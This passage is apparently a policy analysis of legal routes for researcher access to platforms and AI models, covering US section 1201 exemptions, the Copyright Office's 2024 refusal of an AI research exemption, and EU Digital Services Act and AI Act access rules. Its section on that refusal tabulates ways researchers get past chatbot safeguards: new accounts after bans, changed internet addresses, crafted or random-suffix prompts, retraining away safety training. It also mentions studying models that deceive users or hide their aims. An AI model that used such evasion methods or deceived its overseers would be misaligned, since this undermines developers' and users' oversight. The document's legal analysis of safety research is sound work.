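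Two further bans prohibit supplying tools or services for breaking locks, one covering locks that control access and the other covering locks that prevent copying. The Librarian of Congress, who grants temporary exemptions from the main ban, cannot lift either of these (U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021)). A laboratory may therefore be free to break a lock but take a legal risk if it gives its software to another laboratory that wants to repeat the test. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, warned that most people need help to use an exemption, and that without help the exemption could be "a de facto nullity" (NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024)).

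Congress also wrote some permanent exemptions into the law, including for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing, but they don't suit independent researchers well. Encryption researchers must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. For security testing, courts consider whether the tester used the findings solely to protect the computer's owner or shared them directly with the developer. A hired tester can easily meet that standard, but an academic who wants to publish may not.

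### Who decides, and on what evidence

Every three years, the Librarian can grant temporary exemptions for uses that the permanent ones don't cover. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, collects written evidence, holds hearings and makes a recommendation. She must consult NTIA but doesn't have to follow its advice. In 2024 the Librarian adopted her recommendation in full (U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024)). These roles may change, because in June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would move powers from the Library of Congress to the Register. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes it (Mullin (2026), in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*).

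People who want a new exemption have to prove that they need it. They must show that:

- copyright protects at least some of the works
- the planned use is likely to be lawful
- the ban on breaking locks is what prevents that use
- the ban is already causing harm, or probably will within three years

The evidence must show that each point is more likely true than not. The Register doesn't give petitioners the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether a use is fair, and she disregards "mere inconveniences".

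Renewal is much easier. Since 2018 a petitioner has only had to swear that the need for an exemption continues, and the Register recommends renewal unless opponents show that the law or the facts have changed. In the 2024 round, people petitioned to renew 25 of the 26 existing exemptions, and all 25 were renewed. The other one, which had let disabled players modify video games to work with alternative controllers, lapsed because nobody petitioned to renew it. NTIA suggested that the Office contact the people who use an exemption before letting it expire.

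A petitioner who wants to change even a few words of an exemption must make a new request and prove the case in full. Researchers may therefore accept an unclear condition because renewing the exemption is safer than arguing for better wording.

### The security exemption since 2015

Before 2015, temporary exemptions for security research covered little more than flaws in the copy protection of CDs and video games. In 2015, the Librarian of Congress adopted a much wider exemption for consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles, and medical implants that no patient was using. Researchers had to work in a "controlled environment" on a machine they had lawfully acquired, and they lost the exemption if they broke any other law. They also had to wait a year before starting research on anything except voting machines.

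In 2018 the Librarian dropped the list of devices and the word "controlled". Researchers could now study almost any software, including software on equipment in normal use. They could also test someone else's computer or network if its owner or operator agreed.

Until 2021, the exemption covered researchers only if they obeyed every other law, so a minor breach of an unrelated law could also make them liable for breaking the lock. The 2021 revision replaced that condition with a warning that other laws still apply. The Librarian of Congress renewed the exemption in 2024.

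To qualify for the exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, researchers must act "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research", which means testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. They must work in an environment "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". They must also use what they learn mainly to make the kind of device they studied, or its users, safer, and must not use or keep it in a way that helps others infringe copyright.

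These rules suit the car researcher, who can buy the car and test it in an empty car park. They are less useful for testing a chatbot, because the model runs on the developer's computers and the exemption covers testing there only with the developer's permission.

### The exemptions for text and data mining

In 2021 the Librarian also let researchers break locks for text and data mining. One exemption applies to films on disc or sold as downloads, and the other to electronic texts. Both cover only researchers at non-profit universities and the students and technical staff working under their direction.

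The university must own each work or have a licence with no time limit. An American laboratory with only an annual subscription to the journals it mines might therefore not qualify, although the same subscription would give the European laboratory lawful access under EU law. The university must also keep the collection secure and answer copyright owners' reasonable questions about its security.

Until 2024, researchers at other universities could use a collection only to collaborate with the team that had built it or to check that team's results. A University of Chicago laboratory with a large collection of American fiction said it constantly received requests from outsiders who wanted to study their own questions, such as how novels portray climate. The Librarian now allows outsiders to use a collection for their own research if they work at non-profit universities and connect securely to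 the host's server. The host may not send them copies. A researcher who changes jobs can continue a project only if the old university keeps hosting the collection and grants access.

The Association of American Publishers opposed this change. It soon wrote to some supporters who had described their research to the Copyright Office and demanded details of their security measures. NTIA called the "timing, targeting, and tenor" of these letters disturbing. The Register shared NTIA's concern but also recommended letting trade associations make reasonable inquiries on their members' behalf.

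### What remains exposed

The Librarian cannot excuse researchers from obeying other laws or keeping their contracts.

The most serious remaining risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Breaches can lead to prosecution, and companies can sue if they suffer enough loss. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who are allowed to obtain information do not exceed their authorised access just by using it for an improper purpose. But the court left open whether a contract alone can set the limits of someone's access. That question matters more to someone who uses a company's server than to the owner of a car.

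The Justice Department reduced the criminal risk in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. It based its definition of such research on the one in the lock-breaking exemption. It also said it would not prosecute people merely for breaching the terms of a generally available website.

However, researchers cannot enforce this policy in court. It doesn't stop companies from suing or states from using their own computer crime laws, and a later administration could withdraw it. A study of whether a chatbot lies may also fall outside the policy's definition of security research, because a lie is not necessarily a security flaw.

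The exemption does not override contracts, as EU law does for text and data mining for research, and American courts have enforced software licences that forbid reverse engineering. The exemption also does not stop companies from suspending accounts, which is a problem for chatbot researchers but not for the car's owner.

### A constitutional challenge

Researchers have also tried to overturn section 1201 itself. In 2016 Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and the engineer Andrew Huang sued the government in *Green v. Department of Justice*. Green wanted to study the security of devices and publish the results, and Huang wanted to make and sell equipment for editing locked video. They argued that the law violated the First Amendment by restricting research and speech, and that the rulemaking forced people to ask officials for permission to speak.

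In 2022 the appeals court in Washington refused to block the law. The government had conceded that the ban on supplying tools would not cover Green's planned academic book, and that concession helps other researchers who publish. In August 2024 the court rejected the broader argument that the law was unconstitutional in general, because the plaintiffs had not shown that it restricted too much protected speech compared with its lawful uses. Researchers who need to break a lock still depend on Congress or on the exemptions.

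### The petition on AI research

The security exemption doesn't clearly cover research on bias or other harmful behaviour by AI models. A chatbot that gives worse advice to women, for example, may have no security flaw. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers get past access controls on generative AI models to study bias.

Supporters soon asked for the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too. The request came from HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (a group that campaigns for legal protection for security researchers) and OpenPolicy, and academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford joined them. Their final proposal covered "good-faith AI trustworthiness research", meaning tests for bias, discrimination, infringement or harmful outputs. It was not limited to generative AI, and most of its conditions came from the security exemption.

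The supporters argued that researchers feared both lawsuits and the loss of their accounts. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) pointed to the many signatures on the open letter for Longpre and colleagues' safe harbour as a sign that the lack of legal protection probably deterred research. The supporters also cited two specific cases:

- Researchers who tested ways round chatbots' safeguards left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. They ran only a smaller test on it.
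- Midjourney banned Reid Southen twice over his tests of its image generator, then changed its terms to threaten "legal action" against users who tried to infringe others' rights. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project.

The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also wrote to the Office about the value of such research.

Opponents included a software trade association, the bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and groups representing the film, music, games and news industries. They said the exemption was far too broad and could cover any Blu-ray player with an AI feature. They also said the supporters had not identified the locks they needed to break, and that Congress and regulators should settle the rules for such a new technology. Their best argument was that contracts were the real obstacle. At the hearing, a lawyer for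 the entertainment industry said the Office could not help if fear of breaching a service's terms was stopping projects.

NTIA supported an exemption, as long as the research involved breaking locks within the meaning of section 1201. It doubted that several of the techniques broke locks in that sense, and asked the Register to say so explicitly if she agreed. It also wanted to drop the requirement to get the owner's or operator's permission, because the researchers mostly needed to test systems without it. If the Register refused a new exemption, NTIA recommended that she interpret the existing security exemption to cover at least some AI research.

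### Why the Register refused

The Register agreed that the research was important and probably lawful under copyright law. She thought all four fair use factors would favour the researchers if the research involved any copying that needed a defence. She still recommended refusing the proposed exemption, because its supporters had not shown that section 1201 was preventing their work.

Her first reason was that the companies control their own platforms. They can suspend accounts, limit queries or withdraw a model whether or not section 1201 applies. Even the paper by Longpre and colleagues that the supporters had cited said that legal safe harbours do not prevent account suspensions.

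She also found that the researchers' usual techniques did not appear to break a lock.

| Obstacle | How researchers get past it | The Register's view |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Open a new account or borrow a colleague's | A login system is a lock, but most district courts have held that using valid login details does not break it |
| Limits on the number of queries | Wait longer between queries, or change the computer's internet address | Waiting complies with the limit, and changing the address probably doesn't break a lock either |
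| Safeguards against harmful answers | Write prompts that the safeguards fail to stop | Almost endless other prompts get through, so the safeguards do not control access, and the system handles these prompts like any others |
| Safety training | Retrain the model on new data | Even harmless retraining can weaken safety training by accident, so it is unlikely to be an effective lock |

She added that she was not approving of researchers who opened new accounts after a ban. Suzanne Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the decision was not a judgement about the merits of the research (Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*).

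### How well the reasoning holds up

The Register was right that an exemption would not have reopened any accounts. But her first reason doesn't prove that section 1201 is harmless. If a researcher faces both suspension and a lawsuit for breaking a digital lock, removing only one threat may not be enough to let the work go ahead. By her reasoning, one could dismiss either threat because the other would remain.

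Her second reason is stronger. If a clever prompt doesn't bypass an access control, section 1201 gives the developer no claim against the researcher, and an exemption would add little except reassurance. That reading of prompting fits the ordinary meaning of the law. Someone who gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden question has used the service in a way its developer dislikes, but hasn't gained access to anything that was closed to her.

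The evidence of deterrence was also weak, though such evidence is hard to collect. Southen finished his project, so his case shows that bans are a nuisance more than it shows that section 1201 stops research. The supporters could have offered statements from researchers whose university lawyers had blocked a specific project because of section 1201. Supporters of an exemption for text and data mining filed letters from named scholars about projects they couldn't pursue, and they won part of what they wanted.

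Several of the Register's conclusions depend on the limited evidence she had. She called the record on changing internet addresses "thin" and cited one court decision that supported her view. She also accepted that the example closest to traditional lock-breaking was adding seemingly random text to a prompt, a known way to defeat safety training. A developer could still sue a researcher, and the court could disagree with the Register.

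She considered only models that people use through an online service, because the supporters had given no examples of research obstructed on other devices. But a phone maker might ship an encrypted model on its phones, and a team might want to decrypt it to find out whether it discriminates. The law lists decryption as an example of circumvention, and the security exemption might not apply because the team isn't looking for a security flaw. A petition based on a case like this would be more likely to succeed.

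### Why supporters called it a partial win

In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, HackerOne welcomed the finding that most of the techniques do not break digital locks. The Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked for this clarification, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Researchers can now show a cautious university lawyer an official opinion that section 1201 probably doesn't apply to their prompts. In some respects this is more useful than an exemption, because it doesn't expire and researchers don't have to meet a list of conditions.

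The team testing whether a chatbot lies could rely on this opinion when it writes prompts designed to draw out deception. But hacking into the developer's systems to reach the model's internals or other users' conversations could violate both section 1201 and the computer fraud law.

### The tenth rulemaking

The Copyright Office opened its tenth rulemaking in June 2026. On 28 October, after reviewing 43 renewal petitions, it announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). If the Librarian agrees, the security research and mining exemptions should continue from October 2027 to October 2030.

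Renewal took little effort for most petitioners. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, Weinberg describes asking in August to renew an exemption that lets owners of 3D printers use other companies' materials. Nobody objected, and the Office announced in October that it intended to renew the exemption.

The exemption for repairing medical devices shows that a well-established permission can still be at risk. The appeals court in Washington rejected a challenge from two industry groups and ruled that using copyrighted software and data for these repairs is fair use (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*). But opponents have persuaded the Copyright Office to treat the renewal as a new request, so supporters have to submit their evidence again.

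The Office has grouped that request and the petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027 to respond, and replies are due on 22 March. In 2024 the Register invited AI researchers to return in this round if they could show that section 1201 was obstructing their work. New petitions were due by 24 August 2026, so anyone who missed that deadline will probably have to wait until 2030 for an exemption.

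## What makes an access right usable and lasting?

A university in the EU that wants to mine its journals can start immediately without asking permission, but American researchers who need a new exemption to break digital locks may wait three years before they can petition for one. The table compares these two kinds of rule with Article 40, using the EU's research exception as the example for copyright and the security exemption as the example for US law.

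| | EU copyright exception for research | Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | US exemption for security research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Permanent liberty | Permanent claim to data | Temporary permission |
| Who qualifies | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Independent researchers for public data; vetted researchers for the rest | Anyone doing good-faith security research |
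| What they obtain | Freedom to copy and analyse works they can already access | Data about systemic risks in the EU | Freedom to break locks on software they lawfully have, or may test |
| Who decides | The researcher, then a court if the owner sues | The platform for public data; a regulator for the rest | The Librarian of Congress sets the terms, and the researcher judges whether she meets them |
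| Deadline | None needed | "Without undue delay" for public data; 80 working days, extendable, for the rest | None for the research; new petitions every three years |
| Effect on contracts | Overrides bans on mining | No general override, but limits on the conditions a platform may add | None |
| Effect on technical blocks | Locks stay, but the state must help if the owner does not | The platform must supply a suitable interface | Researchers may break the lock, but may not supply tools for it |
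| Protection from retaliation | Only from copyright and contract claims over the mining | None | Only from claims over the broken lock |
| Freedom to publish | Findings yes, copied works no | For non-public data, a duty to publish and no company veto | Yes, but researchers must use findings mainly to improve security |
| Remedy for refusal | Varies by country | Complaint or court for public data; court for the rest | A new petition in the next round |
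| Expiry | None | None for the right; an end date for each project | Three years, unless renewed |

The two liberties are quick to use because nobody has to approve the research in advance. Researchers decide for themselves whether they qualify and accept the risk that a court will disagree. Article 40 can give researchers data that its owner would never sell, but someone has to check each applicant and each request first. Any law that compels a company to share confidential material will therefore involve some delay.

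All three laws give researchers weak protection against retaliation. None of them stops a company from closing the account of a researcher who embarrasses it, and even a failed lawsuit can hurt the researcher. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published research critical of the platform. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but by then the group had spent eight months defending itself. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* reports that platforms have occasionally hinted at legal action against other researchers too.

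### Getting in and knowing what to ask for

Companies are poor judges of who should be allowed to study them. *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA* (Correia de Carvalho, 2024) examined a report on how platforms were handling requests that spring. Most platforms in the report set conditions in their application forms that the Digital Services Act does not contain. Google accepted only researchers based in the EU, and TikTok only those in the EU or the United States. TikTok also asked for a summary of the applicant's literature review. YouTube, TikTok, Meta and LinkedIn all required a copy of the results before publication, though some described this as a courtesy. X approved under 5% of applications.

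There is less evidence that regulators do better. A regulator has no stake in hiding a platform's faults, but regulators had probably approved no requests for non-public data by September 2026. The delegated regulation (EUR-Lex) should at least prevent some of the conditions that platforms used to attach to access, though it does not expressly forbid companies from asking for advance copies of results.

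Applicants for non-public data also have to describe data they have never seen. The other two laws avoid this problem because people who mine journals can read the articles first, and people who test a car have the car. Seiling and colleagues suggest a partial solution for data that a platform leaves out of its research tools but that is visible elsewhere, such as a label on a post. Researchers who can show regulators that this data exists may get the platform to include it. This method doesn't work for internal documents or individual users' viewing histories.

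The problem is made worse because neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by treating data as predefined sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. Such data would be more useful for statistical work than for studying the instructions given to moderators. A definition that expressly covered documents, logs and individual records would exclude this narrow reading. That conclusion rests on legal reasoning, since regulators have not yet ruled publicly on the question.

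The difficulty of applying is better documented. *Research Opportunities and Challenges* draws on an 18-month pilot in which researchers worked with the Commission and national regulators. Regulators and university data protection officers often used different terms and had different expectations from researchers and platforms, which delayed the first requests. The Commission's portal added smaller obstacles. Seiling and colleagues found in September 2025 that both researchers and their institutions had to be registered in EU systems, and that each application could name only one systemic risk. The Commission planned to fix the second problem before applications opened.

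These costs recur because vetting covers only one project. Seiling and colleagues warn that access could become limited to the best-resourced institutions unless universities share facilities and expertise. Correia de Carvalho proposes that platforms use a faster procedure for people whom a regulator has already vetted. If regulators did the same, it would save more time, since a researcher's employer and security arrangements seldom change between projects.

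### How many models come out during one request?

The legal deadlines for a request under Article 40(4) add up to about 33 weeks if the company asks for an amendment and then for mediation. The regulator has 16 weeks to assess the request, the amendment stage adds just over four, and mediation adds another 13.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The three gaps between those releases average about 16 days. The table applies that pace to the Article 40 timetable, as if the same procedure governed access to AI models.

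| What the company does | Maximum time from application | New Google models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the order | 16 weeks | 7 |
| Asks for an amendment | 20 weeks | 9 |
| Asks for an amendment, then mediation | 33 weeks | 14 |

Google may not keep up this pace, but even at a quarter of it, the company would release three or four models before a fully contested request ended.

The calculation also understates how long access takes, because it leaves out the months of preparation, the time the company gets to deliver the data and any extension the regulator gives itself. The delegated regulation does not treat a missed deadline as approval. The researchers in the pilot expected the first decisions in late February 2026. If regulators had still approved no applications by September, anyone who applied in the first week and was still waiting had waited more than 40 weeks for a decision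 due after 16 weeks.

Such a delay would prevent the team that wants to know whether a chatbot deceives its users from studying the current model. The developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the team got its data, so a warning would come too late for most of the people the model had misled. The delay would also rule out testing a model before release or checking a dangerous flaw before attackers use it. Researchers who study social media during elections face the same problem. Correia de Carvalho worried in May 2024 that researchers had already missed chances to study the European Parliament elections that June, and the procedure for accessing non-public data opened 16 months after the vote.

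The team can study a model's past behavior later if the developer keeps the evidence. For example, it could investigate whether last year's model misled patients and whether a later change in training reduced the problem, but it would need the old conversation logs and probably the old model too.

Delay does the least harm to research on methods. A team might study whether a certain kind of training makes successive models more deceptive, or whether a technique for detecting lies from a model's activations works on all of them. It could start with an older model and test its conclusions on newer ones as they appear. The delay would still be a serious setback, especially for a doctoral student, but the findings would have some value.

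### When someone says no

Deadlines help researchers only if missing them has consequences. The rules on companies' objections handle this fairly well. If a company does not answer the regulator's questions about its objection, the regulator must decide on the information it has. If one side acts in bad faith during mediation, the mediator can end the talks, and the regulator's last decision then stands. A company can therefore delay a request for as long as the deadlines allow, but it cannot block one by staying silent. These protections have probably not been tested yet, since they apply only after a regulator has issued an order.

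Researchers have no equally quick way to challenge a regulator that refuses or delays. The best evidence for giving them one is the two Berlin cases over X's public data, which show that a judge can act within the few weeks when election research is useful. Two cases against one company cannot show how courts elsewhere would respond.

### Access that companies took back

Before Article 40, researchers who wanted platform data depended mostly on the companies' consent, and companies repeatedly withdrew it or failed to deliver what they had promised.

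In April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of its users' data, Facebook agreed to share data through Social Science One, an independent body led by two American professors. Researchers received the main dataset almost two years later, in February 2020, after the foundations paying for the project had threatened to pull out. It covered about 38 million web links that people had shared on Facebook, with random noise added to the figures to protect users' privacy. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left about half of its American users out of the dataset, which cast doubt on every study that had relied on the American figures.

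New York University's Ad Observatory gathered its data from volunteers instead of Facebook. Thousands of them installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project stop, and on 3 August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. This also cut off their access to Facebook's advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, which they had been using to study vaccine misinformation. Facebook said its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required this. The agency replied two days later that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

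Twitter's new owner ended free access for academics in spring 2023, and researchers stopped or cancelled more than a hundred projects. Journalists and academics had also used CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Facebook's parent company, Meta, for years to see which posts were spreading fastest. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Meta opened its replacement to academics and non-profit researchers but not to most commercial newsrooms.

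Requiring a company's consent can also distort the research that goes ahead. Meta worked with outside academics to study the 2020 US election, and *Research Opportunities and Challenges* cites that project as an example of how undisclosed changes to a platform's algorithm can bias results. It calls such arrangements "independence by permission". Seiling and colleagues add that access under the old system favoured American researchers, who had closer ties to the companies.

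People remember these cases because they went badly, so they cannot show how often voluntary access fails. TikTok, by contrast, increased access by launching a research tool in 2023. But the failures had different causes, including a mistake in the data, a dispute over privacy, a new owner and the closure of a product, so a researcher could not have avoided them all by choosing a friendlier company. AI developers' promises to embedded evaluators date only from September 2026, and nobody yet knows whether developers would keep them under a new chief executive or after a damaging report.

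### Statute, exemption or promise

| Form | Who can end it | What happens if nobody acts | How the terms improve | Evidence on how well it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent statute | The legislature; courts can narrow it | It continues | Amendments, detailed rules and court rulings | Limited: the EU's research exception dates from 2019, and Article 40's procedure for non-public data opened in 2025 |
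| Renewable exemption | The Librarian of Congress or Congress | It lapses after three years | A new petition | Good: the broad security exemption has lasted since 2015 |
| Voluntary promise | The company | It continues until the company changes its mind | Negotiation | Good on how promises end, poor on how often |

The most important difference is that a statute stays in force when nobody acts, whereas an exemption lapses unless somebody asks for it every three years. A statute therefore protects even researchers who have no lawyers and don't know about the next review. The exemption for disabled video game players lapsed in 2024 because nobody asked to renew it.

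Renewal creates paperwork, but it has also let officials improve the temporary exemptions. They widened the one for security research in 2018 and 2021 and the ones for text mining in 2024. The permanent exemption for security testing, which Congress wrote into the same law in 1998, has not improved and still suits independent researchers badly.

However, the improvements came from petitions for new or wider exemptions, not from expiry, and researchers could file those petitions even if existing exemptions never expired. A permanent rule that officials had to reconsider every three years could bring the same gains without the risk of an accidental lapse. This conclusion rests on how the procedure works, because the United States has never run its rulemaking that way. Regular expiry might still have a benefit of its own, because it forces officials to look at the subject even when no one in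 government cares about it.

Article 40 creates the right of access but leaves the detailed procedure to the Commission, which can change it without asking the European Parliament and member states to amend the Act. This makes the procedure easier to correct, but it also delayed access. Seiling and colleagues date the Commission's first call for evidence to April 2023 and its draft to October 2024. Researchers could not request non-public data until October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the Act. If a law on AI models had a similar delay, many of the models it was meant to cover would be out of use before researchers could request access.

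Permanent laws can be reopened too. On 4 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* announced an evaluation of the whole Act. Comments are due by 22 January 2027, and the Commission hopes to finish by November 2027. The announcement does not propose changing Article 40 or mention researcher access among the provisions under review, but its list is not complete. Roschier's *Digital Omnibus* places the evaluation within a wider review of EU digital rules planned for 2026 to 2029.

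Changes to other laws could also affect researchers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a definition of "scientific research" to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) argues that this definition could become an important reference point for other EU laws. The Commission is also consulting on a harmonised copyright exception for research, which would need its own definition. Article 40 takes its definition of a research organisation from the copyright directive, so a change made for copyright reasons could alter who can become a vetted researcher. A harmonised exception could also help researchers who now face different rules in each country.

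### Political pressure on the Digital Services Act

The US government opposes much of Europe's regulation of American technology companies, and it has powers that a single company lacks. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the Act. The other four lead organisations that study or oppose online hate and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was already a permanent US resident. He went to court, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

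The bans targeted individuals, so they may deter researchers more than they deter the Commission. A European academic who studies platforms may want to attend American conferences or work at an American university. Many researchers in the Irish regulator's survey feared repercussions months before the bans. Nobody has measured whether the bans have led anyone to abandon a project.

Trade pressure on Europe's technology rules grew in 2026. On 21 July, 25 members of Congress urged President Trump to act against them (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). The lawmakers wanted an investigation under Section 301, a trade law that lets the president impose tariffs on countries with unfair practices. They targeted the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*) and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition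 law for the largest technology companies.

Trump announced an investigation three days later, but the immediate cause was a competition case, in which the EU had just fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. He said the penalties against American companies would be "entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff, according to *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026). In October the administration again linked lower tariffs on European steel to softer enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The threats are relevant to researcher access mainly because they show what the United States is prepared to do over European technology law.

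Most of the pressure on Article 40 itself has come through the case against X. Republicans in Congress called the decision to fine the company secret censorship, although Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* points out that the Act required the decision to be published. The US government supports X's appeal. If the court overturned the fine on legal grounds, that could do more lasting damage to the right than hostile speeches.

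So far, the Commission has continued to build and enforce researcher access. It adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, just before a deadline in trade talks with the United States, as Tech Policy Press noted. It fined X that December and accepted the company's plan for researchers in July 2026. But if the Commission became more cautious, outsiders would find it hard to tell, because it does not have to announce investigations it decides not to open.

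A claim like Article 40 is more exposed to political pressure than a liberty because it depends on enforcement. Changing the text of Article 40 would require the European Parliament and the member states to agree in public, but enforcement could weaken simply through fewer staff, slower decisions or smaller fines. A university can keep mining its journals whatever the Commission is negotiating in Washington, while vetted researchers get nothing until a regulator sends an order and someone is willing to enforce it.

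## Which laws already reach frontier models?

From January 2027, researchers will be able to use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to request data about ChatGPT. The other laws that apply to frontier models require developers to assess risks, publish documents or admit inspectors, but they do little to help researchers who have no official appointment.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, 2026), more than three times the threshold for designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that this figure covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI must meet the extra duties within four months of notification, by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services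 Act*).

The Act defines a search engine as a service that takes a query on any subject, searches in principle all websites and returns results in any format. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web, even though it writes an answer instead of listing links. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) supports this reading by citing a recital in the EU's AI Act, according to which a chatbot can work as a search engine. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it also answers many questions without searching (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*).

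The Commission did not say exactly where the search engine ends. The table shows how far Article 40 probably extends.

| Part of OpenAI's work | Covered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers based on a web search | Yes | This function led to the designation |
| Conversations without a web search | Disputed | The chat function may be a "related system" of the search engine |
| The model behind ChatGPT | Disputed | It produces the search answers, but the Act regulates services, not models |
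| Models OpenAI has not released | Almost certainly not | They are not part of a service offered to people in the EU |

Earlier designations suggest that the Commission will apply the Act narrowly to chat. It designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging, and WhatsApp for its public channels. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that most conversations may fall outside the Act. The Act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for.

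That line is hard to draw because ChatGPT determines automatically when to search, and may do so halfway through a conversation. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches the web in response to 46% of queries. They argue that the law should treat its other answers the same way because they serve the same purpose for the user. This is a reasonable argument about the Act's purpose, but it stretches a definition that refers to searching websites.

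Vermeulen and Lemoine offer another way to include chat. OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine and "related systems", and they think chat may be one of these systems. Vetted researchers can request data to study the risks OpenAI must assess, so reading this duty broadly would also widen what they can request. Marco Bassini, a law scholar at Tilburg University, treats the question as open in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*.

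The Commission said in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the Act if they were integrated into a designated service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X that covers the chatbot Grok. These steps suggest that the Commission will examine how a model behaves inside a designated service, but they don't settle whether a researcher could get the model's internal activations, which may not count as "data" under Article 40.

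### Two requests to OpenAI

Suppose the university team that wants to know whether a chatbot deceives its users narrows its question. It now asks whether ChatGPT misreports what it finds on the web about medicines. The team applies to the Irish regulator, since OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, and requests:

- 20,000 answers to questions about medicines from the past three months, without users' names, in which ChatGPT had searched the web
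- the pages ChatGPT retrieved for each answer, and the ones it cited
- the results of any tests OpenAI ran on measures to reduce such errors

This request would probably qualify. It concerns public health, which is on the Act's list of systemic risks, and it stays within the search function. The third item also concerns whether OpenAI's own measures work, which vetted researchers may study. AlgorithmWatch structured its request about Google's AI Overviews similarly. The main difficulty would be privacy, because people reveal illnesses when they ask about medicines. The regulator might let the team read the answers only in a secure environment.

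A second team wants the activations of a model that OpenAI is still training, to find out whether the model hides its aims from its developers. This request would almost certainly fail, because the model has no European users and so is hard to connect to a risk from the designated service. It may be the more important of the two requests for alignment research, since a developer can still change a model before releasing it.

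If the first team asked for answers that ChatGPT gave without searching, the outcome of its application would depend on the dispute over chat. A cautious team might request those answers in a separate application so that the dispute would not delay the rest.

A good application filed at the start of January 2027 should get a decision by about the end of April, if the regulator keeps to the standard limit. The German regulator's experience is discouraging, since researchers withdrew six of the eight applications for platform data it had received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

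The quicker route, which covers public data, gives researchers less from ChatGPT than from a social network because ChatGPT shows most of its answers to only one person. Users can publish custom versions of ChatGPT, and researchers might ask for data about those. But the route may not cover them, because Lorente and Gardhouse class custom versions as a feature of an online platform, and the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine. OpenAI will also have to publish an archive of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT.

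### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates models directly, whether or not they search the web. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance when its documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

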